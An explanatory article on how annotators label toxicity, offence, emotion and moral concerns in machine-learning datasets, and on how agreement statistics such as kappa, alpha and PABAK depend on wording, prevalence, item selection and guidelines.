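# Annotator agreement on moral and mental-state labels in machine-learning datasets

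## What annotators are asked when they label morality or minds

Much of the data that developers use to train and test language systems consists of labelled texts, and many of the labels come only from human judgement. For example, someone read a comment and marked it toxic, or read a sentence and marked it angry. The people who do this work, called annotators, may be crowd workers who earn a few cents per answer, students with weeks of training, or experts. Each text, image or scenario they label is called an item.

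Normative labels, such as "toxic", "harmful", "offensive" and "wrong", evaluate something, such as a comment under a news article. Mental-state labels, such as "the author meant to offend", ascribe an emotion, an intention or a belief to someone. Annotators disagree about both kinds. If competent speakers disagree about which comments are hateful or which sentences are angry, does that show that nobody can define these words? And what does a model learn from the conflicting labels?

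Datasets of moral and mental-state labels differ in the type of question annotators answer as well as in topic, which complicates comparing agreement between the two. One might expect annotators to agree more about minds than about morals, because an author either did or did not mean to offend, while people dispute whether there are moral facts.

### How a labelled dataset is made

Dataset builders first choose which items to label. A random sample is rarely suitable, because most text contains neither abuse nor moral talk. *Social Bias Frames* (2019), which introduced a corpus of 44,671 posts labelled for offence and stereotype, cites an estimate that toxic posts make up 4% of online content. Its builders therefore drew heavily on forums for offensive jokes, white-supremacist sites and banned Reddit communities, and 44.8% of the posts in the corpus count as offensive. Trager, Ziabari and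 colleagues (2022) took a similar approach to the 16,123 Reddit comments in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. A program scored each comment for its closeness to a list of moral words, and about half the sample came from the top 5%. The share of toxic or moral items in a dataset depends on how its builders chose them, and is a poor guide to how common such items are in ordinary writing.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) starts with a schema, which lists the labels and what distinguishes them. A guideline then explains how to apply the schema to a text, and a prompt is the question annotators see on the screen. Guidelines range from one sentence to a manual. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months with lectures, readings and practice rounds, then kept five of them, partly because they agreed well with the others. Selecting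 for agreement probably raised the corpus's agreement figures somewhat, although the training also encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of consensus.

Usually three to five annotators label each item, often with little context. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, the raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. The Reddit annotators did not read the original posts either.

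The last step turns several answers into one label. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, describe it for Civil Comments, where raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". They count a comment as toxic when at least half its raters chose one of the two toxic answers. Most comments have four raters, so a comment that two of them called toxic gets the same label as one that all four did. To evaluate its models, *Social Bias Frames* instead counted "maybe" and "probably" as yes, averaged the answers, and thresholded the average at one half to get the label.

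*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators do not normally record which guideline rule led them to their answer. If two annotators disagree, a later user of the data cannot tell whether they relied on different rules or applied the same rule differently.

### Four questions about one comment

Suppose a man describes his divorce in an online forum and someone replies, "You walked out on your own kids, you selfish coward. I hope they never speak to you again." A dataset builder who wants a label for this reply can choose from at least eight questions to ask annotators.

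| Type of question | Normative family | Mental-state family |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict: what the annotator herself judges or feels | Is it wrong to post this? | What do you feel when you read it? |
| Reading: what the text expresses | Does it voice a moral concern? | Does it express anger? |
| Attribution: what was in the author's mind | Does the author believe that the man did wrong? | Did the author mean to hurt him? |
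| Prediction: how other people would judge or react | Would other people call it unacceptable? | Would it offend other people? |

The same annotator may answer these questions differently. She may think that the man deserved the reply, and so see nothing wrong with it. She can still read a moral concern in it (parents should not desert their children), suppose that the author meant to hurt, and expect most readers to wince. Her "moral" label would then be negative or positive depending on which row of the table the dataset's builders had picked.

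The questions also differ in what could show an answer to be mistaken. When annotators give their own verdict, there is little to check beyond whether they paid attention and were sincere. A reading can be checked against the words and the conventions for using them. The author can correct an attribution, at least in principle, and researchers can check a prediction by surveying the people it is about.

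The table's two columns also overlap. Saying that the author believes the man did wrong ascribes a belief, so it is a mental-state label with a moral belief as its content. "Offensive" fits both columns too, because it criticises a comment and implies something about how people feel when they read it. A fair comparison of moral and mental-state labels has to stay within one row, because comparing annotators' own verdicts about wrongness with their readings of anger changes both the topic and the type of question, and either could cause a gap in agreement.

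### What existing datasets ask

Datasets with "moral" in their names often record annotators' interpretations of what a text expresses, rather than their own moral views. This is true of the moral-foundations corpora, which take their labels from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into domains such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. Trager and colleagues' coding guide instructs annotators to determine whether the author "is communicating a moral attitude" or a related emotion or judgement. A tweet demanding that immigrants obey the law goes under Authority, even if the annotator thinks the law is unjust. The guide also has a category for thin morality, meaning evaluation that names no particular domain. Its example is "John is a good man", which annotators can label without having an opinion of John.

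When the text alone doesn't show which moral concern it expresses, annotators start labeling what they think the writer believes. The coding guide discusses a message stating that everything now going on with abortion is "reprehensible". The message is clearly moral, but its moral domain depends on who wrote it. A defender of civil rights might be expressing a concern with equality, and a conservative Christian a concern with purity. Trager and colleagues asked annotators to rely on objective evidence in such cases and to mark how confident they were.

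Annotators labelling toxicity often have to predict how someone will react to a comment. Perspective, a service run by Google's unit Jigsaw, has long been the usual tool for scoring toxicity automatically. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Slides about the service, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, give the annotators' question with "you" in place of "someone". That change means annotators consider their own reaction instead of predicting what strangers would do. The same slides describe the aim as classifying "the emotional impact of language", which defines a normative label in terms of mental states.

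*Social Bias Frames* relied more on prediction, asking annotators whether a post could be considered "offensive to anyone". Its builders chose this wording because earlier work had found that it catches more of the offensive posts. In the same task, they asked annotators to attribute a motive by judging whether the post's author seemed to intend offense.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured how much such wording matters in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by asking the same workers two questions about the same tweets. The first was whether a tweet was offensive to them, and the second was whether it could be seen as offensive to anyone. Five workers judged each of the 1,351 tweets. For tweets in African American English, when workers had no further information about the author, 26.9% of answers to the first question were yes, compared with 42.5% for the second. The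 direction of this gap follows logically, since a tweet that offends the worker offends at least one person, but its size does not.

Agreement also differed, with a kappa of 0.48 on the question about anyone and 0.30 on the question about oneself. (Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly.) The percentage of agreeing pairs barely differed, at 76% and 74%. Workers answered both questions side by side, which may have led some to exaggerate the contrast, but the topic, texts and people were the same, so the wording is the obvious explanation. When Sap and colleagues told other workers which dialect a tweet was in, fewer of them expected it to offend anyone, but the drop in their own offence was too small to be statistically significant.

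Annotators can also agree on a wrong prediction. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023), Democrats, Republicans and Independents labelled comments from the YouTube channels of American news networks. Each annotator reported her own offence and guessed that of people with other political allegiances, and the researchers could check the guesses against what those people reported. Republicans guessed worst, expecting, for instance, that Independents would take offence at a comment demanding prison for Trump and everyone else associated with "the insurrection", when most did not. Yet *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), which analyses the same labels, found that Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted other groups' offence than when they reported their own. A shared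 stereotype would be enough to produce this agreement.

Mental-state labels raise the same choice. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, note that a question about the emotion in a sentence can concern the reader's feeling, the writer's state, or the reaction the writer hoped to provoke. They asked three annotators to answer from their personal viewpoint and attribute the modest agreement partly to that instruction. This is their interpretation, since they had no comparison group answering a question about the writer.

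Even with the same wording, however, labels can differ. Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, and researchers increasingly use large language models in its place. Yue and Vance gave one of these models, Claude Haiku 5.5, the same question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used. The model labeled 22% of comments toxic, compared with 7.6% based on the raters' votes. Much of the excess came from comments that address someone. Among comments that the raters had not labeled toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

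### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that impose a rule

Besides choosing a question, dataset builders decide how much annotators' own beliefs should shape the answers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A descriptive guideline encourages annotators to follow their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A social scientist who studies attitudes to hate speech needs this kind of data. A prescriptive guideline sets out one belief that annotators must apply whether or not they share it, which is what a platform needs if it wants a model to enforce its content policy.

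Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap, and the dataset's builders can look for the fault and fix it. Under a descriptive guideline, a split vote may reflect the difference in judgment that the builders hoped to record, or it may come from an annotator's inattention, and the votes alone don't show which.

Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by having three groups of 20 crowd workers label the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what others might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines and was told to set personal feelings aside. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content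 that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to that group.

| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The agreement level of 0.20 should not be taken as an estimate for hate speech in general, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one and balanced each group between men and women, both to encourage disagreement. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Annotators told to judge objectively, with a two-clause definition, agreed no more than those asked for their personal feeling, while those given long guidelines agreed more.

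Few existing datasets are clearly descriptive or clearly prescriptive. Of eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse, Röttger and colleagues rated three as strongly descriptive, two as strongly prescriptive, and the other six as in between. One of these six, from Talat and Hovy (2016), gave annotators eleven criteria for hate speech, including the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to judge for themselves what was problematic.

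### Two senses of "definition"

The prescriptive group worked from an operational definition, a rule in the guideline that says when to apply a label, whether or not it matches ordinary usage. Philosophers who ask whether "wrong" or "angry" can be defined usually want an analytic definition, which uses other terms to state conditions that competent speakers accept as determining what the word applies to. Success with an operational definition is weak evidence about an analytic one. Two platforms could write contradictory rulebooks, train their annotators well, and both reach a kappa of 0.78. Their annotators would have shown that they can follow a rule, but this wouldn't mean that either rulebook captured what people mean by "hateful".

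Operational definitions can also fail to do what they were designed to do. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) examined a non-moral task in which annotators decide what kind of selling point a sentence in a commercial document makes. Experts had broken three categories down into nine yes/no criteria. Disagreement was concentrated in a few of these criteria, and nearly half the sentences that fit any category fit more than one, although the scheme allowed only a single label. Some of these problems call for redesigning the categories. But when annotators repeatedly split on one criterion, the cause may be a badly drawn boundary or a legitimate difference between annotators, and Rair and colleagues leave it to whoever reads the votes to decide which.

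## How agreement is measured, and when two figures can be compared

In Sap and colleagues' experiment, raw agreement was almost the same whether workers were asked if a text offended them or if it could offend anyone, but kappa was much lower for the first question. This can happen because kappa also depends on how often workers answer yes. Anyone comparing moral labels with mental-state labels therefore needs to know which statistic each dataset's builders used and what affects it besides the annotators' judgement.

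All these statistics measure reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Reliable labels can still lack validity, the degree to which a label records what it is meant to record. Artstein and Poesio (2008) note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They also take disagreement as a sign that some annotators are mistaken or that the scheme does not suit the material. That inference fits readings and attributions better than annotators' own verdicts, since two annotators can report different feelings and both be right.

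### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

For two annotators, percentage agreement is the number of items they give the same label divided by the total number of items. With more annotators, researchers count the pairs of annotators who agree on each item. If two of three annotators call a comment toxic and one does not, one pair out of three agrees, so the comment scores 1/3. The figure for the dataset is the average score over all comments. With three annotators and two possible labels, this average cannot fall below 1/3.

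Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the comments. Two people who answer at random agree on half the items when there are two equally likely answers, and on a third when there are three. Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a conversation in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

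Most coefficients correct for this in the same way. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A chance-corrected coefficient divides the agreement annotators achieved above chance by the maximum they could have achieved above chance. It is negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

The coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement, C. In Jacob Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, C is the probability that two annotators would agree if each gave each answer at her usual rate, regardless of the item. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 version, which handles more than two annotators, pools everyone's answers. C is then the sum of p² over all the answers, where p is an answer's overall share. Both coefficients are called kappa, although Fleiss's extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's. A paper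 that reports "kappa" may therefore mean either.

The choice between Cohen's method and pooling usually matters little. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One uses "statement" 40 times and the other 30 times. Cohen's method gives a chance agreement of 0.54 and a kappa of 0.348, while pooling gives 0.545 and 0.341. The gap shrinks as annotators are added, and in a study with 18 annotators the values never differed beyond the third decimal place. Pooling makes more sense for crowdsourced labels, because the aim is to learn whether other workers would produce the same labels, not to describe the habits of those who took part.

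### Graded answers: alpha and correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) says the purpose of alpha is to show how far researchers can trust data to represent something worth analysing. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. When every disagreement counts equally, it is nearly identical to Fleiss's kappa but includes a correction for small samples.

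The two differ when answers form a scale. With alpha, the researcher sets a distance between each pair of answers, so that a disagreement between "very toxic" and "toxic" can count for less than one between "very toxic" and "not toxic". This choice can change the result a great deal. In *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* (Du and Hoste, 2025), four students rated the valence of 94 short YouTube clips (how negative or positive the expressed emotion was) from 1 to 5. For the same set of ratings, made from the text alone, alpha was 0.33 when any difference counted as full disagreement and 0.64 when the distances followed the order of the scale.

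Some researchers use correlation instead. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected labels for 58,009 Reddit comments, with 27 emotions and "neutral" to choose from. For each emotion, they correlated each annotator's answers with the mean of the other annotators' answers to the same comments, then averaged these correlations. They preferred this to kappa because it is easier to interpret and suits a project in which 82 annotators labelled different comments.

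Correlation measures how closely annotators' answers rise and fall together, so on a graded scale, an annotator who always answers one point higher than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague without ever giving the same answer. Comparing an annotator with the mean of several colleagues' answers also tends to give a higher correlation than comparing her with one colleague, because individual quirks partly cancel out in the mean. Across the emotions in *GoEmotions*, the correlations and Cohen's kappa were correlated at 0.85, so the two measures rank emotions similarly, but a correlation of 0.5 doesn't indicate the same level of agreement as a kappa of 0.5.

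### What rarity does to a coefficient

The labels in *Social Bias Frames* show how strongly prevalence, the share of items to which a label applies, affects these figures. Workers judged whether a post was offensive or lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author seemed to belong to that group ("in-group speech"). For offensiveness, 44.8% of posts counted as positive, so chance agreement was 0.448² + 0.552², or about 0.505. Workers agreed 76% of the time, which gives (0.76 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.51, the alpha that the paper reports. The same calculation for the other questions follows.

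| Question | Answer options | Share positive | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Coefficient by the formula | Reported alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 3 | 44.8% | 76% | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Targets a group | 2 | 50.9% | 74% | 0.500 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Lewd | 3 | 7.9% | 94% | 0.854 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| In-group speech | 3 | 4.6% | 94% | 0.912 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Lewdness and in-group speech have the same raw agreement but very different alphas because annotators mark in-group speech less often. If two annotators agree on 940 of 1,000 posts and apply the label equally often, each marks 30 posts that the other doesn't. For lewdness, each marks 79 posts, so they share 49, or 62% of the posts each marked. For in-group speech, each marks only 46, so they share 16, or 35%, and nearly all their agreement is on posts that neither marked. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is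 rare, the coefficient is close to the share of one annotator's positive labels that the other confirms.

The formula in the table assumes two possible answers, so it is only approximate for the three questions that also offered "maybe". It reproduces the reported alpha for group targeting, the one question with two options. For in-group speech, it gives a value far above the reported alpha, and rounding in the 94% cannot explain the gap. The corpus's builders attribute the low alpha to both the skew and the subtlety of the judgement. The formula is also sensitive to small differences when prevalence is this low, since a prevalence of 3.8% instead of 4.6% would by itself lower the calculated value to 0.17.

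The rarity of yes answers also seems to be the main reason kappa was lower for workers' own offence in Sap and colleagues' figures. Putting the reported shares of yes answers, 26.9% and 42.5%, into the formula gives coefficients of 0.34 and 0.51, close to the actual 0.30 and 0.48. This check is rough because those shares come only from the tweets in African American English.

Whether to remove the effect of rarity is a matter of dispute. Trager and colleagues found mostly low kappas for the moral labels in their Reddit corpus and attributed this to the scarcity of moral comments. They therefore also reported a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, PABAK, on which agreement was medium to high. For two answers,

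PABAK = 2A − 1

This is the general formula with chance agreement fixed at one half, which assumes that annotators without any information would say yes and no equally often. It gives 0.88 for both lewdness and in-group speech, so the difference between them disappears.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, arguing that reliable annotators can tell categories apart and that indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement when one category is very common. In the Reddit corpus, for example, 323 of the 16,123 comments (2%) express a concern with purity, by majority vote. Two annotators who each marked 2% of the comments at random would agree on 96% of them and reach a PABAK of 0.92. A high PABAK shows that most labels match, which is useful to someone who needs mostly correct labels, but it cannot show that annotators recognise purity. Readers can judge for themselves if a paper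 gives the raw agreement and the prevalence next to the coefficient.

### How the choice of items raises or lowers agreement

The choice of items affects kappa by changing the prevalence of each label. Suppose each post is either toxic or not, and each annotator, working alone, judges 90% of both kinds correctly. Any two annotators will agree on 82% of posts, whatever the mix. If 44.8% of the posts are toxic, which is the share labelled offensive in *Social Bias Frames*, their kappa would be 0.64. In a random sample of online content, with toxic posts at the 4% that *Social Bias Frames* cites, it would be 0.21, although the annotators are just as accurate. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens therefore count non-random sampling among the common errors and warn that the bias can be substantial.

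Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. A researcher who writes scenarios for a dataset can make half of them plainly wrong, such as a nurse stealing a patient's painkillers, and half plainly acceptable. This removes borderline cases, and the even split keeps chance agreement low. Annotators will then agree very often, which shows that the scenarios conveyed what their writer intended. But it is weak evidence of how the same people would judge comments found online, where the facts are incomplete and the tone is uncertain. Choosing disputed posts, as Röttger and colleagues did, lowers agreement.

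Removing disputed items after labelling also raises agreement. For example, three annotators might label 100 comments yes or no, using both answers equally often, and be unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. Each split comment scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so average agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60. If the researcher discards 15 of the split comments and the answers stay evenly balanced, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.76, although no label has changed. Discarding all 30 would raise agreement to 100% and kappa to 1.

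*GoEmotions* shows how a measure of agreement can depend on the stage at which it is computed. Before training a model, Demszky and colleagues dropped every emotion label that only one annotator had chosen, and kept the 93% of comments that still had a label. Agreement measured on that version would be higher than the agreement among the original answers. The researchers also released all the original answers, including those for some 4,000 comments on which no two annotators chose the same label. They report that at least two annotators shared a label on 94% of comments, but when the first three annotators shared no label, two more labelled the comment, which made a match more likely.

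### Conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between two agreement figures can be attributed to the difference between moral and mental-state labels only after other causes have been ruled out. Both figures must use the same coefficient and, if it is alpha, the same distances between answers. Label prevalence should be similar, and so should the way the items were chosen and filtered.

The two figures should also have been computed with the same number of answer options. In Civil Comments, merging "toxic" and "very toxic" turns every disagreement between those two answers into agreement, and it also changes how much agreement is expected by chance. A coefficient computed from the four original answers may therefore not be close to one computed from the merged answers, even though the raters are the same.

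Training and instructions can affect agreement more than any other factor. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, long guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on the same posts. Artstein and Poesio add that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, in which case nobody else could reproduce their labels from the written instructions. As they summarise it, Krippendorff recommends at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently and follow instructions fixed in advance. Annotators are no longer independent once they discuss their labels. Early in Trager and colleagues' project, annotators talked through their disagreements and sometimes changed labels as a result. Agreement computed on the changed labels would partly reflect the discussion.

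Papers often print a coefficient without an interval, which makes sampling error easy to overlook. Showing that agreement exceeds chance is not enough, because almost any serious annotation effort will produce that result. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the coefficient on many random resamples of the data. When two intervals overlap widely, there is little reason to rank agreement on one label above agreement on the other.

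Published comparisons often fail several of these conditions. *Social Bias Frames* describes its average alpha of 0.45 as substantially higher than in earlier work on toxic language, for which it cites a figure of 0.22. But 0.45 is an average over five questions, including one on lewdness, which had the highest alpha. The corpus also draws on sources that bring the share of offensive posts close to one half. The two figures therefore don't establish that its annotators were more consistent than the earlier ones, though they may well have been.

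The simplest remedy is to ask the same people both questions about the same texts, as *Social Bias Frames* did with offensiveness and intent to offend. Even then, prevalence and the number of options may differ between the questions.

### When annotators may choose several labels

Many emotion and moral datasets let annotators attach more than one label to an item, which tends to lower agreement coefficients. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026), three research assistants labeled 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness.

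Suppose one annotator marks a passage as fear and sadness, and another marks it as sadness only. A simple calculation that compares whole answers would record complete disagreement. Comparing each emotion separately would show agreement on seven of the eight, but for six of those, the annotators agree only in leaving the label out. Each emotion applies to a minority of passages, so most such agreements are expected by chance, and the correction for chance removes them. This leaves the disagreement over fear and the agreement on sadness.

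Annotators also differ in how many labels they use. One of the three assistants supplied at least one emotion for 1,593 passages and a second emotion for 1,258 of them, while another supplied an emotion for only 184. Öhman and colleagues insist on separating blanks from explicit "no emotion" answers, because someone who leaves a field empty has not judged that the passage lacks emotion. A researcher who counts blanks as "no" will record disagreement where one annotator may have skipped the passage.

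Alpha can give partial credit for overlapping answers if the researcher defines a distance between sets of labels. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* lists software for data with several values per item. But this distance can reasonably be defined in more than one way, and Artstein and Poesio warn that each definition gives a different alpha for the same labels. So although partial credit makes the result fairer to the annotators, it also makes it harder to compare with results from other datasets.

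### Why "moderate" agreement is a convention

Papers often describe coefficients in words, most commonly using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On their scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial", with higher values "almost perfect". Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 a low standard.

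The alpha of 0.51 for offensiveness in *Social Bias Frames* is thus "moderate" on one scale and too low for any conclusion on the other. Röttger and colleagues' 0.78 is "substantial" on the first scale but supports only tentative conclusions on the second. Neither scale accounts for prevalence, the number of options or how items were selected, so the same word can describe annotators of very different skill. Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of practice in their field, call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* observes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the labels will be used. A platform that deletes posts on one person's judgement needs more consistency than a researcher who averages thousands of answers.

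### Newer measures

Some researchers, dissatisfied with low coefficients for emotion, have proposed other measures. Du and Hoste recommend reporting the Absolute Annotation Difference (AAD) alongside kappa and alpha. For ratings on a scale, AAD is the distance between two annotators' answers to the same item, |x − y|. For named emotions, they place each emotion on a plane according to its average valence and arousal (how calm or excited it is) and measure the straight-line distance between the two emotions the annotators chose.

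The measure shows where annotators disagree, which a single coefficient would not. When the students rated valence from text, 53% of pairs gave the same answer and another 40% were one point apart, so most disagreements were about how positive or negative a clip was rather than which of the two it was. Among the named emotions, annotators most often confused contentment with joy.

AAD does not correct for chance, however, so it can overstate agreement. When the students in the same dataset rated arousal from text, 72% of pairs were identical or one point apart, but alpha, calculated using the order of the scale, was only 0.01. Two people choosing at random and evenly from five points would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and more often if they favoured the middle.

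Alpha for valence was higher for clips with text, sound and picture together than for clips with sound alone (0.52 against 0.48), although slightly fewer pairs of ratings were within a point of each other. Du and Hoste suggest that large disagreements were rarer or milder for the full clips. Their percentages offer limited support, since the average squared difference between two ratings works out a little higher for the full clips (0.95 against 0.91). Alpha also depends on the disagreement expected by chance, which must explain the higher value. Ratings of the full clips were more spread out over the scale, so the same distance between two annotators lowered alpha less.

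Öhman and colleagues propose measuring disagreement about whether an emotion is present separately from disagreement about how intense it is. They do this for the English portion of BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset in which between 5 and 30 people rated each of 5,655 texts from 0 to 3 on every emotion. Disagreement about presence depends on how evenly annotators divide between zero and any higher rating. Disagreement about intensity is the average distance between the ratings above zero, provided there are at least three such ratings. Two texts with the same overall disagreement can differ on these measures, because annotators may dispute whether the writer is angry in one text and how angry she is in the other. Neither measure corrects for chance, so an emotion that rarely occurs will show little disagreement about presence because almost everyone answers zero.

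## Agreement on toxicity, harm and moral judgement

Published agreement on normative labels ranges from almost none to almost perfect. In 2024, crowd workers who labelled online texts for sexism reached an alpha of 0.02. In 2026, three annotators reached 0.95 when they read short descriptions of acts and rated how virtuous or wrong the acts were. The two studies used different texts, instructions and annotators, so neither figure measures how well people agree about morality in general.

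### Sexism in online texts and in Parliament

The figure of 0.02 comes from Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They had 43 crowd workers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 texts from two English datasets, one on sexism and one on misogyny. The workers saw the relevant parts of the original guidelines, and each text received up to 23 labels.

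Pooling many answers recovers some information even when alpha is this low. If r is the reliability of one person's answer, the reliability of the average of n people's answers is roughly

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.02 and n at 23, this gives 0.32. The majority vote of the new workers agreed modestly with the original labels, with an alpha of 0.25 and raw agreement of 70.8%. Answering "no" every time would have produced higher raw agreement, 78%, because the original annotators had marked only 346 of the 1,600 texts as sexist or misogynistic. By majority vote, the new workers marked 503 as sexist or misogynistic.

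Careless work could also produce an alpha near zero. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent it by recruiting only workers with at least 500 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating. Workers' answers to surveys about social attitudes predicted how readily they called a text sexist, so the labels were not pure noise.

Experts with plenty of time do better, but their agreement can still be low. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) reports on two researchers who each spent about 40 hours labelling 300 speeches found by a keyword search for women's voting rights. They could read up to five speeches before and after each one. They looked for hostile sexism, which degrades women or seeks to control them, and benevolent sexism, which praises women for qualities such as purity in ways that restrict their roles. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 for hostile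 sexism, 0.27 for benevolent sexism and 0.34 for sexism of any kind. Kappa was 0.64 when they judged whether the speaker was for or against women's political rights.

Most of that gap comes from the correction for chance. The researchers agreed on the speaker's position for 79% of the speeches. After discussing their disagreements, they counted 22% of the speeches as sexist. If each of them had originally used that label about as often, a kappa of 0.34 would correspond to raw agreement of 77%, close to the 79% for position. Chance agreement would be about 66% for sexism but only 42% for position, which had four possible answers. Even so, on the same assumption, when one researcher called a speech sexist, the other did so only about half the time.

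Sometimes the annotators agreed that a speech was sexist but disagreed about the type of sexism. In 1923, Sir A. Steel-Maitland told the Commons that trained women could do certain kinds of police work better than any man, but only those kinds. One annotator marked the speech as hostile and the other as benevolent, and after discussion they settled on both. In other cases, they chose different labels because they judged the speaker's attitude differently. F. E. Smith said in 1913 that nobody dared fight an election on female suffrage. One annotator took this as opposition to suffrage and marked it as hostile sexism, while the other took it as support and found no sexism.

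### Moral concerns in posts and news

In the older moral corpora, annotators label which moral concerns a text expresses. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, released in 2020, contains about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as the 2016 American election and Hurricane Sandy, with at least three trained annotators per tweet. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, 2024) combined it with the Reddit corpus of Trager and colleagues and a set of news articles to train a classifier. They note that the builders of both social-media corpora reported kappa and PABAK, the variant that removes the effect of label rarity, and they describe the PABAK values as medium.

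Nguyen and colleagues counted a Reddit comment as expressing a concern if at least one annotator had marked it, while Trager and colleagues required at least half the annotators to have marked it.

| Concern | Share of comments marked by at least one annotator | Share marked by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.5% | 12.6% |
| Authority | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Loyalty | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| Purity | 9.8% | 2.0% |

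The two columns use slightly different versions of the corpus, with 17,886 and 16,123 comments. About half the comments that at least one annotator labelled as concerned with care kept that label after the vote, compared with about one in five for purity.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the one-vote rule by arguing that annotators rely on moral intuition and are more likely to miss a concern than to imagine one. The figures for purity do not show whether they are right. If each of three annotators marked purity by mistake on one comment in 40, about 7% of comments would have at least one mistaken mark, which is nearly the whole difference between the two columns. A model trained under the one-vote rule would then learn mostly from mistakes. If instead the lone annotator was usually right, a model trained on the majority vote would learn to overlook most concerns with purity.

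*EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024) labels moral judgements on single events rather than whole texts. An event is any action or occurrence that an article mentions, such as a speech, an attack or a vote. Annotators read the whole article, marked the words that name events, and decided whether the author or a quoted source passed moral judgement on each event. If so, they chose one of ten categories, the positive and negative sides of five moral foundations (such as care and harm, or fairness and cheating). The annotators were five students doing research in language processing, and they trained together over several rounds of discussion. All five then labelled the same 25 articles, which contained 3,194 events.

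| Task | Lowest kappa for a pair | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the events | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Deciding whether an event carries a moral judgement | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Choosing among ten categories, for moral events only | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that recognising a moral judgement is harder than telling the ten kinds apart, but the comparison is not quite even. Annotators chose among the ten categories only for events already identified as moral, which excluded many of the borderline cases. The correction for chance also affects the two tasks differently. Across the whole dataset, 21% of events are moral, so chance agreement on whether an event is moral is about 67%. Chance agreement on the category is about 19%. If the 25 shared articles are typical, the annotators gave the same answer 84% of the time on whether an event was moral and 78%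 of the time on its category, so raw agreement was higher on the task that Lei and colleagues consider harder.

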